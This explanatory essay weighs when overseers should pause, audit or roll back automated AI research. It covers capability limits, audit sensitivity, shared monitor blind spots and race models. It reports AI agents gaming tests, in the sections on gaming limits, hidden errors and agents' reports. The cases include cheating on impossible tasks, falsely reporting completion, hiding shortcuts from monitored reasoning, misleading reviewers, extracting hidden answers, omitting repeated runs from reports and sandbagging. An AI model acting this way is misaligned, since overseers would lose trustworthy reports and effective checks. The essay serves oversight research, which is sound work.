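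A monthly ceiling also allows a high total risk. A laboratory that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would face a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than if it ran at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly, though assessors would still have to estimate that hazard.

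### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

Because hazard is hard to measure, OpenAI has proposed limits based on model capability. In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common requirements that would determine when laboratories may keep scaling, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. Two months later, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested a way to measure progress toward such limits.

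Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, and a lower figure means better predictions. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would stop at an agreed limit until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough to go further.

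On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Their reason is that people may be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even one that is perfectly aligned. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would need safeguards before each increase in AI ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

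Capability limits track the possible loss from an error better than the chance that one exists, because a program can be contaminated or clean whether its models are weak or strong. A larger possible loss justifies an audit even when there is less reason to suspect contamination, so a capability limit could mark the point at which overseers must switch to stricter audits. They would still need those audits to find out whether the program was contaminated.

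Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that then teaches it to solve scientific problems and write code.

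The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A limit on loss would treat them as equal because both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a broader index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. Laboratories that reached the limit could also keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path.

The loss figures aren't comparable between companies either, because each measures loss on its own private code. OpenAI's essays include no outside checks, whereas Kaplan raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the laboratories. Without such checks, the company that wants to continue would also score its own results, so agreeing on a limit in advance would do little to solve the original problem.

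A limit based on perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the evaluator METR who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing, but prefers it to computing power alone. AI research is speeding up partly because laboratories get more from the same computing power, and a limit on computing power would not account for those gains.

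### How a company could game the limits

Companies can also obey the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could deliberately make its models do badly on tests of research ability. During a pause, it could generate training data for later use. It could also have a customer produce the data and sell it back, so that capability research would count as inference. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would have auditors look for signs that a model was hiding its abilities.

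An automated research program has another weakness because its own agents may run the tests that decide whether it has reached a limit. Suppose a rule requires a halt if more than 5% of results fail when repeated. Agents under pressure to keep the program running could favor small, safe experiments whose results are easy to repeat. The failure rate would fall without the important results becoming any more reliable. It would be harder for agents to lower the rate this way if outside auditors chose which results to repeat at random and gave more weight to those that support the most later work.

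### When a rule binds at the wrong time

Even a rule that companies follow honestly can halt the work too early or too late. The AI Futures Project would begin strict limits at about the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give up AI. It worries that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached that one. Starting earlier would set a precedent and build experience, but it would use up time while systems are less capable, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is less valuable.

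In Gan's model, some kinds of delay can raise the chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, restricting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models. Restricting research to models at least 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay late, when the models are most dangerous.

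A ceiling on hazard avoids this problem but makes the delay unpredictable. Gan's ceiling delays progress by 25 months instead of 12 if productivity is half the fitted value, and by 52 months if it is a quarter. A regulator must therefore choose whether to accept more risk or a longer delay if safety research is less productive than expected.

A monthly ceiling can even exclude the plan with the lowest total risk. In one variant, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, but half of what people learn at the start stops being useful. The best 12-month pause begins in month 9 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%. A ceiling of 15% a month rules out a pause that early, because it wouldn't provide enough protection for the final models. The best permitted pause begins in month 13.5 and leaves a 32% chance of catastrophe.

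Adaptive limits can correct some of these mistakes, but they bring back some of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. A laboratory may argue for a higher limit whenever it is about to reach the current one. One safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would justify raising the limit. For example, a regulator could allow more agents only after outside auditors had planted errors in the program and found that its checks caught at least 80% of them.

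## Can hidden errors be found in time?

A regulator who lets a program expand because its checks caught 80% of planted errors assumes that the checks would catch about the same share of real ones. The other views on halting also depend on *s*, the share of contaminated programs that an audit catches. An early pause achieves little if today's audits are poor, and waiting for an alarm before halting is risky if errors stay hidden until other work depends on them.

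### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that an automated program could convince its overseers that a dangerous model is safe even if none of its agents is trying to deceive them. They imagine an alignment research program whose agents assess whether the next model is safe. If the assessment is good enough, that model joins the program and helps to assess its own successor, so one mistaken assessment can undermine all the later ones.

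Some research tasks have clear standards of success. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or a piece of code works. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without such standards fuzzy. One example is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge, such as checking whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment about them is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers doesn't help much in those cases, because they tend to make the same mistake.

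Whole fields have made such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, with little evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

Physics recovered because later work exposed the error, and people who would continue a program in order to learn hope for the same. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later work corrects errors in most fields. This works well for research on AI capabilities, where a developer can train a model, measure it and try again. But nobody can safely test whether a powerful model is dangerous by releasing it and waiting. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the model's behavior in situations that matter.

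Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it.

This argument concerns where automated research is heading, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how many errors reviewers miss. They do cite developers' tests of visible misbehavior. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues concede that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily.

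### How training can hide errors

Developers train agents partly on human approval, so errors that reviewers notice should become rarer. The remaining errors will then mostly be ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose 100 programs each contain one error. In 80 of them the error is obvious, and an audit has a 90% chance of catching it. In the other 20 the error is subtle, and the chance is 10%. The audit catches 74 errors, so its sensitivity is 74%. Training then prevents 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 8 obvious and 18 subtle. The same audit now catches only 9 of these 26, so its sensitivity falls to 35%.

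Training has still helped, because the audit misses 17 errors instead of 26. But the overseers may go on trusting the old figure. If they do, and their suspicion starts at 5%, they will lower it to 1.3% after the program passes the audit, when it should be 3.3%.

The result is much worse if agents learn to disguise errors instead of avoiding them. If half of the obvious errors that training removes return in a subtle form, there are 8 obvious errors and 54 subtle ones. The audit then misses 49 of the 62, almost twice as many as it missed before the training.

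*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar result in one of Google's own training runs. Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the second pair of figures refers to all the shortcuts the model took, a monitor that relied on the model's own account could have caught at most 89% of them before the penalty and 64% after it.

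This shows how training can make a check less sensitive without anyone changing the check, although it was a single run and the shortcuts were not errors in research reports. If training has rewarded agents for passing a check, fewer alarms from that check are a poor reason to be less suspicious.

### Ten checks with the same blind spot

Overseers can try to make up for weak checks by running many of them. If each check misses half of all errors and the checks are independent, ten of them together miss 0.5¹⁰ of errors, or about 0.1%. The calculation changes if some errors are invisible to every check. In the last column of the table, each check still misses half of all errors, but 20% of errors cannot be detected by any check.

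| Number of checks | Errors missed if checks are independent | Errors missed if 20% are invisible to all checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

A single check performs equally well in both cases, so testing each check separately would not reveal the difference. If the initial chance of contamination is 20%, a program that passes ten independent checks has a 0.02% chance of being contaminated. If the checks share the blind spot, the chance is 4.8%, and a hundred more checks of the same kind would not lower it. A different kind of audit, at a cost of 1, would be worthwhile if it caught more than 23% of the errors that the first ten checks missed.

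The blind spot also lowers the level of suspicion at which overseers should discard the results instead of auditing them. Suppose that, in the worked example, running all ten checks reduces the payoff by only 1. Auditing is then better than discarding the results up to a suspicion of 89% if the checks are independent, but only up to 32% if they share the blind spot.

Overseers can estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between two independent checks, but the estimate leaves out errors that neither check can detect. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a program has 100 errors and each check finds 50. If both checks can detect every kind of error, they will have about 25 in common, which gives the right estimate of 50 × 50/25 = 100. If neither check can detect 20 of the errors and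 each still finds 50, the overlap rises to about 31 and the estimate falls to 80.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

The same problem arises when overseers combine results that are each sound on their own. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Scheming is very unlikely if the papers are independent, but the danger may be much greater than it appears if the papers all depend on one theory of how AI models behave.

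Suppose the overseers begin with a 20% probability that the model is scheming, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.0004%. Now suppose the papers all rely on one theory, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the results would look just as reassuring for a scheming model. The probability of scheming after ten papers would then be 2.4%, and ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change it. Research that reduced the chance of the theory being wrong from 10% to 2% would lower the probability of scheming to 0.5%.

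The overseers may not know which assumptions the papers share. Human reviewers can share biases, as agents from the same model family do. Asking an agent to select a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the overseers would then have to trust the agent's selection.

### Research that a benchmark can score

Errors should be easiest to find when a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score, determines whether the work succeeded. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied this kind of work at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

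Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour and receive a score from a separate evaluator. The score combined three to five benchmarks and rewarded improvement on all of them. Before training, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. An AI monitor also had to approve the code. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

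For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost all of them held in Petri, an automated audit that places a model in difficult simulated conversations. If an error had affected only the agents' own scores, the gains would probably not have appeared in all these tests. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalize, so a high score on a single test is much weaker evidence.

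The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and each winning agent method was the best of about 150. When scores are noisy, the top score tends to overstate how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would on average be about 5 points too high. The bias is smaller if some methods are better than others. Overseers can remove it by testing the winner on an evaluation that wasn't used to choose it, as Chen and colleagues did with Petri.

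A later experiment had less protection against hidden errors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours its best attempt scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, that score was no longer an independent test.

### Detected cheating and total cheating

An AI monitor also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score. In 10, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none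 became a reported result.

The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. If the monitor caught 80% of cases, it missed about 10. If it caught half, it missed 39, and if it caught a fifth, it missed 156. Reviewing the suspicious cases again can remove false alarms but can't find cases the first search missed. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more determined to earn a high score might be harder to catch.

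A program in which more errors have been found can have fewer left, if its checks catch a larger share of them. Suppose one laboratory finds 8 errors with checks that catch 80%, and another finds 1 error with checks that catch 10%. Each program had about 10 errors, but the first now has about 2 left and the second has about 9.

The problem also affects measurements of what AI can do. METR (2026) found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

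The agents in the Anthropic study stopped after 48 hours or when their scores stopped improving. That rule limits the computing power a search uses but does not check for errors. A run whose scores kept rising because of a flaw in the benchmark would continue until its time ran out. To protect against hidden errors, overseers would need a second rule, such as stopping the search when scores rise on the visible benchmarks but not on the hidden one.

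### What the agents' reports leave out

A report can be misleading even when its score is correct. In the Epoch AI test where agents had to invent a training method, Owen and Bye found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had each repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its report, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them in its report.

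The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or came from existing work. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training and excluded the parts that broke the terms of the task. Without those changes, the figure would have been 35%. Most statements in the reports were not directly false, so a fact-checker comparing each sentence with the data might have found little to object to.

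GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, also presented its result without mentioning the human method as a source. It had probably seen the method in its training data, and it searched the code for the method's name and based its work on part of the method.

Overseers should therefore set *s* much lower for an audit that covers only the agents' reports than for one that also covers their working records. In this case, the records revealed the repeated runs and the borrowed ideas. They may reveal less in future if agents learn in training to leave such things out of their reasoning, as happened at Google.

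### Research without a score

Many research questions have no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

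The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but their conclusions did not follow from their evidence. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model that works with tables receives unfamiliar data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no internal signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

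The mistake was a wrong conclusion drawn from correct numbers, so rerunning the code would not have exposed it. The agent had supplied a script that reproduced every result in the paper, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent data. An audit can therefore detect nearly all altered results while missing nearly all bad inferences from accurate ones.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it objected that six failed signals could not establish a general conclusion. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting the early drafts, both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

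Both papers were bad, so it isn't clear how reliable the AI reviewer was. A reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them, and it would be useless to overseers who need to tell sound work from flawed work. Favorable reviews are equally hard to interpret. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated five papers by agents as favorable or borderline for a workshop, but nobody compared the reviewers' standards with human decisions.

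Ordinary human review is not a reliable standard either. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The original authors were much better informed than typical reviewers, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers they reviewed, and they may have preferred their own approach.

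Two rejections are too few to establish a failure rate. If half of such papers deserved rejection, two out of two would still fail a quarter of the time. A rejection also doesn't prove that the research program was contaminated, since reviewers reject work for being dull or badly written too. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Together, these results justify more suspicion of an agent's open-ended conclusions than of a gain that has held up on a hidden benchmark.

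Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent's assistants invented or misrepresented results. More encouragingly, the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Such checks are worth having, but with so few cases the true detection rate could easily be as low as 55%. The five also include only the misreports that the researchers could recognize.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. An expert reviewing the work after one day could have questioned the direction with five-sixths of the time left. By the end, the agents had added many more experiments to an approach that needed replacing. For open-ended research, a short early audit may therefore prevent more wasted work than a thorough one at the end.

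### Testing auditors with planted errors

Overseers can measure their auditors' sensitivity directly by hiding known errors in research reports and counting how many the auditors find. They should do this in a copy of the program, so that no later work builds on the false results. Bowkis and colleagues propose a version in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. The exercise would show which kinds of error go undetected and how serious they are.

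A small test estimates *s* only roughly. If auditors find 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. With a pause cost of 1, the threshold of suspicion at which the overseers should roll back instead of auditing could be anywhere from 18% to almost 60%. Finding 80 of 100 planted errors would narrow the range for this threshold to between 25% and 42%.

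The choice of planted errors matters even more than their number. In the earlier example, training removed mostly obvious errors, which lowered an audit's sensitivity from 74% to 35%. A test that still planted the old mixture of four obvious errors for every subtle one would still give 74%. An agent told to hide errors could produce harder ones, perhaps harder than most honest mistakes. Testing with both the old mixture and the agent's errors would show how much the result depends on difficulty, but neither would reveal a blind spot that the testers share with the auditors.

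Real research can provide some of the missing cases. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects whose outcomes the agents don't know, and tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot. In the second kind of test, non-experts would audit the work and the expert would know the right answer, which imitates the position of people overseeing agents that know more than they do. Laboratories could also collect errors that earlier audits missed and later work exposed, then check whether new auditors would have caught them.

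### Choosing between a pause and a rollback

The evidence supports different responses to different kinds of result. The table applies the worked example's gain of 10 and loss of 90 to four cases. The studies support the order of the cases, but they don't measure *p* or *s*, so the values shown are illustrative.

| Result in question | Suspicion *p* | Available audit | Sensitivity *s* | Cost of the pause | Best choice |
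|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain that held on a hidden test | 1% | Repeat the test | 0.8 | 1 | Continue |
| Benchmark gain with no hidden test | 5% | Run a hidden test | 0.8 | 1 | Pause and audit |
| Open-ended conclusion | 20% | Rerun the code and read the report | 0.3 | 1 | Roll back |
| Open-ended conclusion | 20% | Experts review the full records | 0.8 | 3 | Pause and audit |

For open-ended work, the choice between a pause and a rollback depends mainly on whether experts are available. When overseers put the chance of contamination at 20%, a pause that costs 3 is worthwhile only if the experts catch more than 72% of contaminated programs. If they catch fewer, the overseers should discard the result.

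A selective rollback could be enough. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the experiments ran correctly and the original authors found a few minor results interesting. Overseers could therefore keep the data and code from such a project and discard only what depended on its conclusion.

Discarding a doubtful conclusion is most justified when the conclusion concerns the safety of a powerful model, because the possible loss is larger and people are less able to judge the work. If the loss is 900 instead of 90, the suspected chance of contamination is still 20%, and pausing loses 3, an audit is better than a rollback only if experts catch more than 97% of contaminated programs. None of these studies comes close to showing that people or AI reviewers can catch that many in open-ended research.

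## What does a pause cost, and what does it produce?

A pause can cause four kinds of loss: benefits arrive later, machines and staff stand idle, people stay exposed to existing systems, and rivals catch up. In the worked example, even a perfect audit cannot justify a pause if these losses total 9 or more. Two people who agree on how many hidden errors an audit would find can therefore still disagree about halting if they estimate the losses differently.

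### Later benefits, idle machines and continued exposure

A pause may delay the benefits by much less than its own length. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that pauses for the first 12 months reaches the final milestone only 5.2 months late. Its computing power quadruples during the pause, so once it starts work, it needs about 11 months to reach the milestone instead of 18.

Pausing only one part of the work can matter even less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a six-week delay to one pretraining run would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. A rule that no new model may help with AI research for its first 14 days would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Overseers should therefore identify the step that limits the program's pace, because pausing any other step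 would have little effect.

The lost time is harder to value. Gan's estimate that customers would lose 4.1% to 13% of five years of service depends on how fast AI develops. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the 13% rises to 43%, because customers then get nothing for four of the five years. Bostrom's figure of a 0.2% chance of dying per month of delay applies only to work that brings superintelligence closer. No sound figure exists for a typical research program, whose results could be worth a great deal or nothing.

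There is no sound figure for idle resources either. Under the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, a company may use its computing power only to serve customers, and whatever customers don't use must stand idle. Gan assumes that half of a company's computing power normally goes to capability research. On that assumption, up to half could stand idle. The loss is much smaller if the company halts only one line of work and moves the computing power to others, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra.

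The risk from continued exposure, which Gan calls state hazard, depends heavily on when the pause comes. The chance of catastrophe rises from about 0.2% a month at the start of the scenario to about 45% a month by the end (a hazard rate of about 0.6 a month). Both figures assume a 75% risk at full speed. Overseers can also reduce the exposure by withdrawing the systems, but users then lose access to them.

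An early pause can reduce total exposure to dangerous models. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. The laboratory has more computing power when it resumes, so it spends less time running each dangerous model before moving to the next. A pause that starts after month 12.8 has the opposite effect.

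### How much of a lead a pause gives up

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If one laboratory stops and its rivals keep to this trend, their time horizons will grow as follows.

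| Length of the pause | Growth in rivals' time horizons |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

The loss from a doubling may be small for a laboratory whose customers want short answers, but large if the doubling lets a rival's agents carry out research without help. The estimate also comes largely from software tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

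Ordinary work may also lag far behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so ordinary work would trail the benchmark by 18 months even if both improved equally fast. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than forecast. If so, a month's pause gives up less useful ability than the table suggests.

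The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American methods. These estimates imply that each month of an American halt would shorten the lead by a third to two thirds of a month, or 10 to 20 days if all American companies paused for a one-month audit.

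A laboratory that halts alone may lose more, because its competitors at home can keep learning from one another and some may be only slightly behind. The estimates for the two countries do not show how long it could safely pause.

### Why rivals may race at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a model first posted in December 2025 to explain why two rivals might both rush to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if each expects to be worse off as a result.

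The first to deploy pays *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each rival *D*. The slower rival receives a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,
follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however bad the catastrophe would be.

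Suppose *I* is 4, *D* is 100, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes the whole prize. Leading is then better than following when the prize exceeds 5, but deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 30. If the prize is 20, the leader expects to lose 8 and the follower expects to lose 20. Each would rather lead, although both would do better if neither deployed.

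Doubling *D* to 200 leaves the first threshold at 5 and raises the second to 55. A worse catastrophe therefore widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range in which the two race at an expected loss.

Concern about safety can make the race worse. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, is 100, and one rival believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 70%. It would prefer to deploy first even if the prize were worthless, because it thinks this prevents an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 4. This reason to deploy first becomes stronger as *D* increases.

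A liability that only the leader pays does change the threshold for racing. In the example, a penalty of 100 for an unsafe deployment would raise it from 5 to 30. A penalty of 200, twice the damage to each rival, would raise it to 55. Because a catastrophe harms both rivals, 55 is the lowest prize at which deployment is worthwhile for the two together.

Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. This deters developers more than Tan's formula suggests, because the formula applies the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe. Losing 40 with certainty deters an uncertified deployment as much as a 20% chance of losing 200. The method still depends on how well the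 certifier can detect hidden errors.

Sharing the prize also works, but the slower rival would have to receive about 45% of it to raise the threshold to 55. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, paid for out of the gains from the race, to speed up safety research. If this raised the chance of a safe system from 80% to 95%, deployment would have a positive expected value for prizes above 9.5 instead of 30. Rivals would then race at a loss only for prizes between 4.2 and 9.5.

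### What changes if rivals can stop

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy immediately with the same risk. Suppose instead that the other deploys with probability *q*, and that both receive 0 if neither deploys. At a prize of 20, deploying still loses 8 on average, while waiting loses 20*q*, so waiting is better if *q* is below 40%. If *D* is 200, waiting is better if *q* is below 70%. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the choice again, and a larger one favors waiting.

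Tan's thresholds also omit what the rivals could learn by waiting, which Tan leaves for future research. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can cause premature deployment but also too much delay, because firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting to learn this way is valuable only if people can survive the first failure and study it.

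In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which two firms respond to each other's decisions to stop. Developing more advanced technology raises the hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and this danger lasts until both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but a rival that continues erodes those earnings.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race has a limit. Suppose the disaster hazard is 5% a year. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue only while another year of development would raise its profits by more than 5%. Once the gain falls below 5%, either firm can stop and expect the other to follow. The rivals in Tan's model don't have this option, because the game ends when one of them deploys.

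If a firm learns of its rival's decision to stop only after a long delay, stopping first is unattractive, and both may race until disaster strikes. With fast enough detection, both eventually stop, but they go too far while each waits for the other. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on this overshoot, which halves when the average detection time halves.

The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible. Faster detection encourages a firm to wait for its rival to stop first, but it also lets a firm that stops first persuade its rival sooner.

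Fudenberg and Koh report a public exchange from January 2026 that fits this account. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. However, stopping is permanent in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while a laboratory that pauses for an audit plans to resume. A rival that knows this has less reason to stop as well.

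*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Tan's through different reasoning. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

These models explain why a laboratory might fear pausing alone, but they don't show that it must race. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The evidence so far is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down. But Lifland estimates that the voluntary steps that followed would delay progress by only days or weeks. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would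 delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

### How much safety the extra time buys

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so researchers could not have studied those dangers in them. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

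Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow the growth of capabilities while laboratories continue training and studying models. He does not measure how much safety a month of such research produces.

In an online debate, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research roughly estimated that if AI advances very quickly, people might have only a few months between the automation of AI research and systems far beyond human ability, with perhaps 7% of effort going to safety. A two-year delay with 70% of effort on safety would increase both the time available and the share of effort about tenfold.

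Greenblatt guesses that a pause that increased work a hundredfold in this way would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by a half, or perhaps a third. That implies steeply diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in work removing only about 18% to 29% of the remaining risk.

The pause could still be worthwhile. Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 30% and considers a takeover about as bad for people alive today as the death of three fifths of them. Halving the risk would then be equivalent to saving 9% of lives (0.15 × 0.6). If each year of delay is as bad as losing 0.5% of lives, a two-year pause is equivalent to losing 1%. At the death rate of 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, the loss is 5%. At that rate, cutting the risk by a third, which is equivalent to saving 6% of lives, would barely justify the pause.

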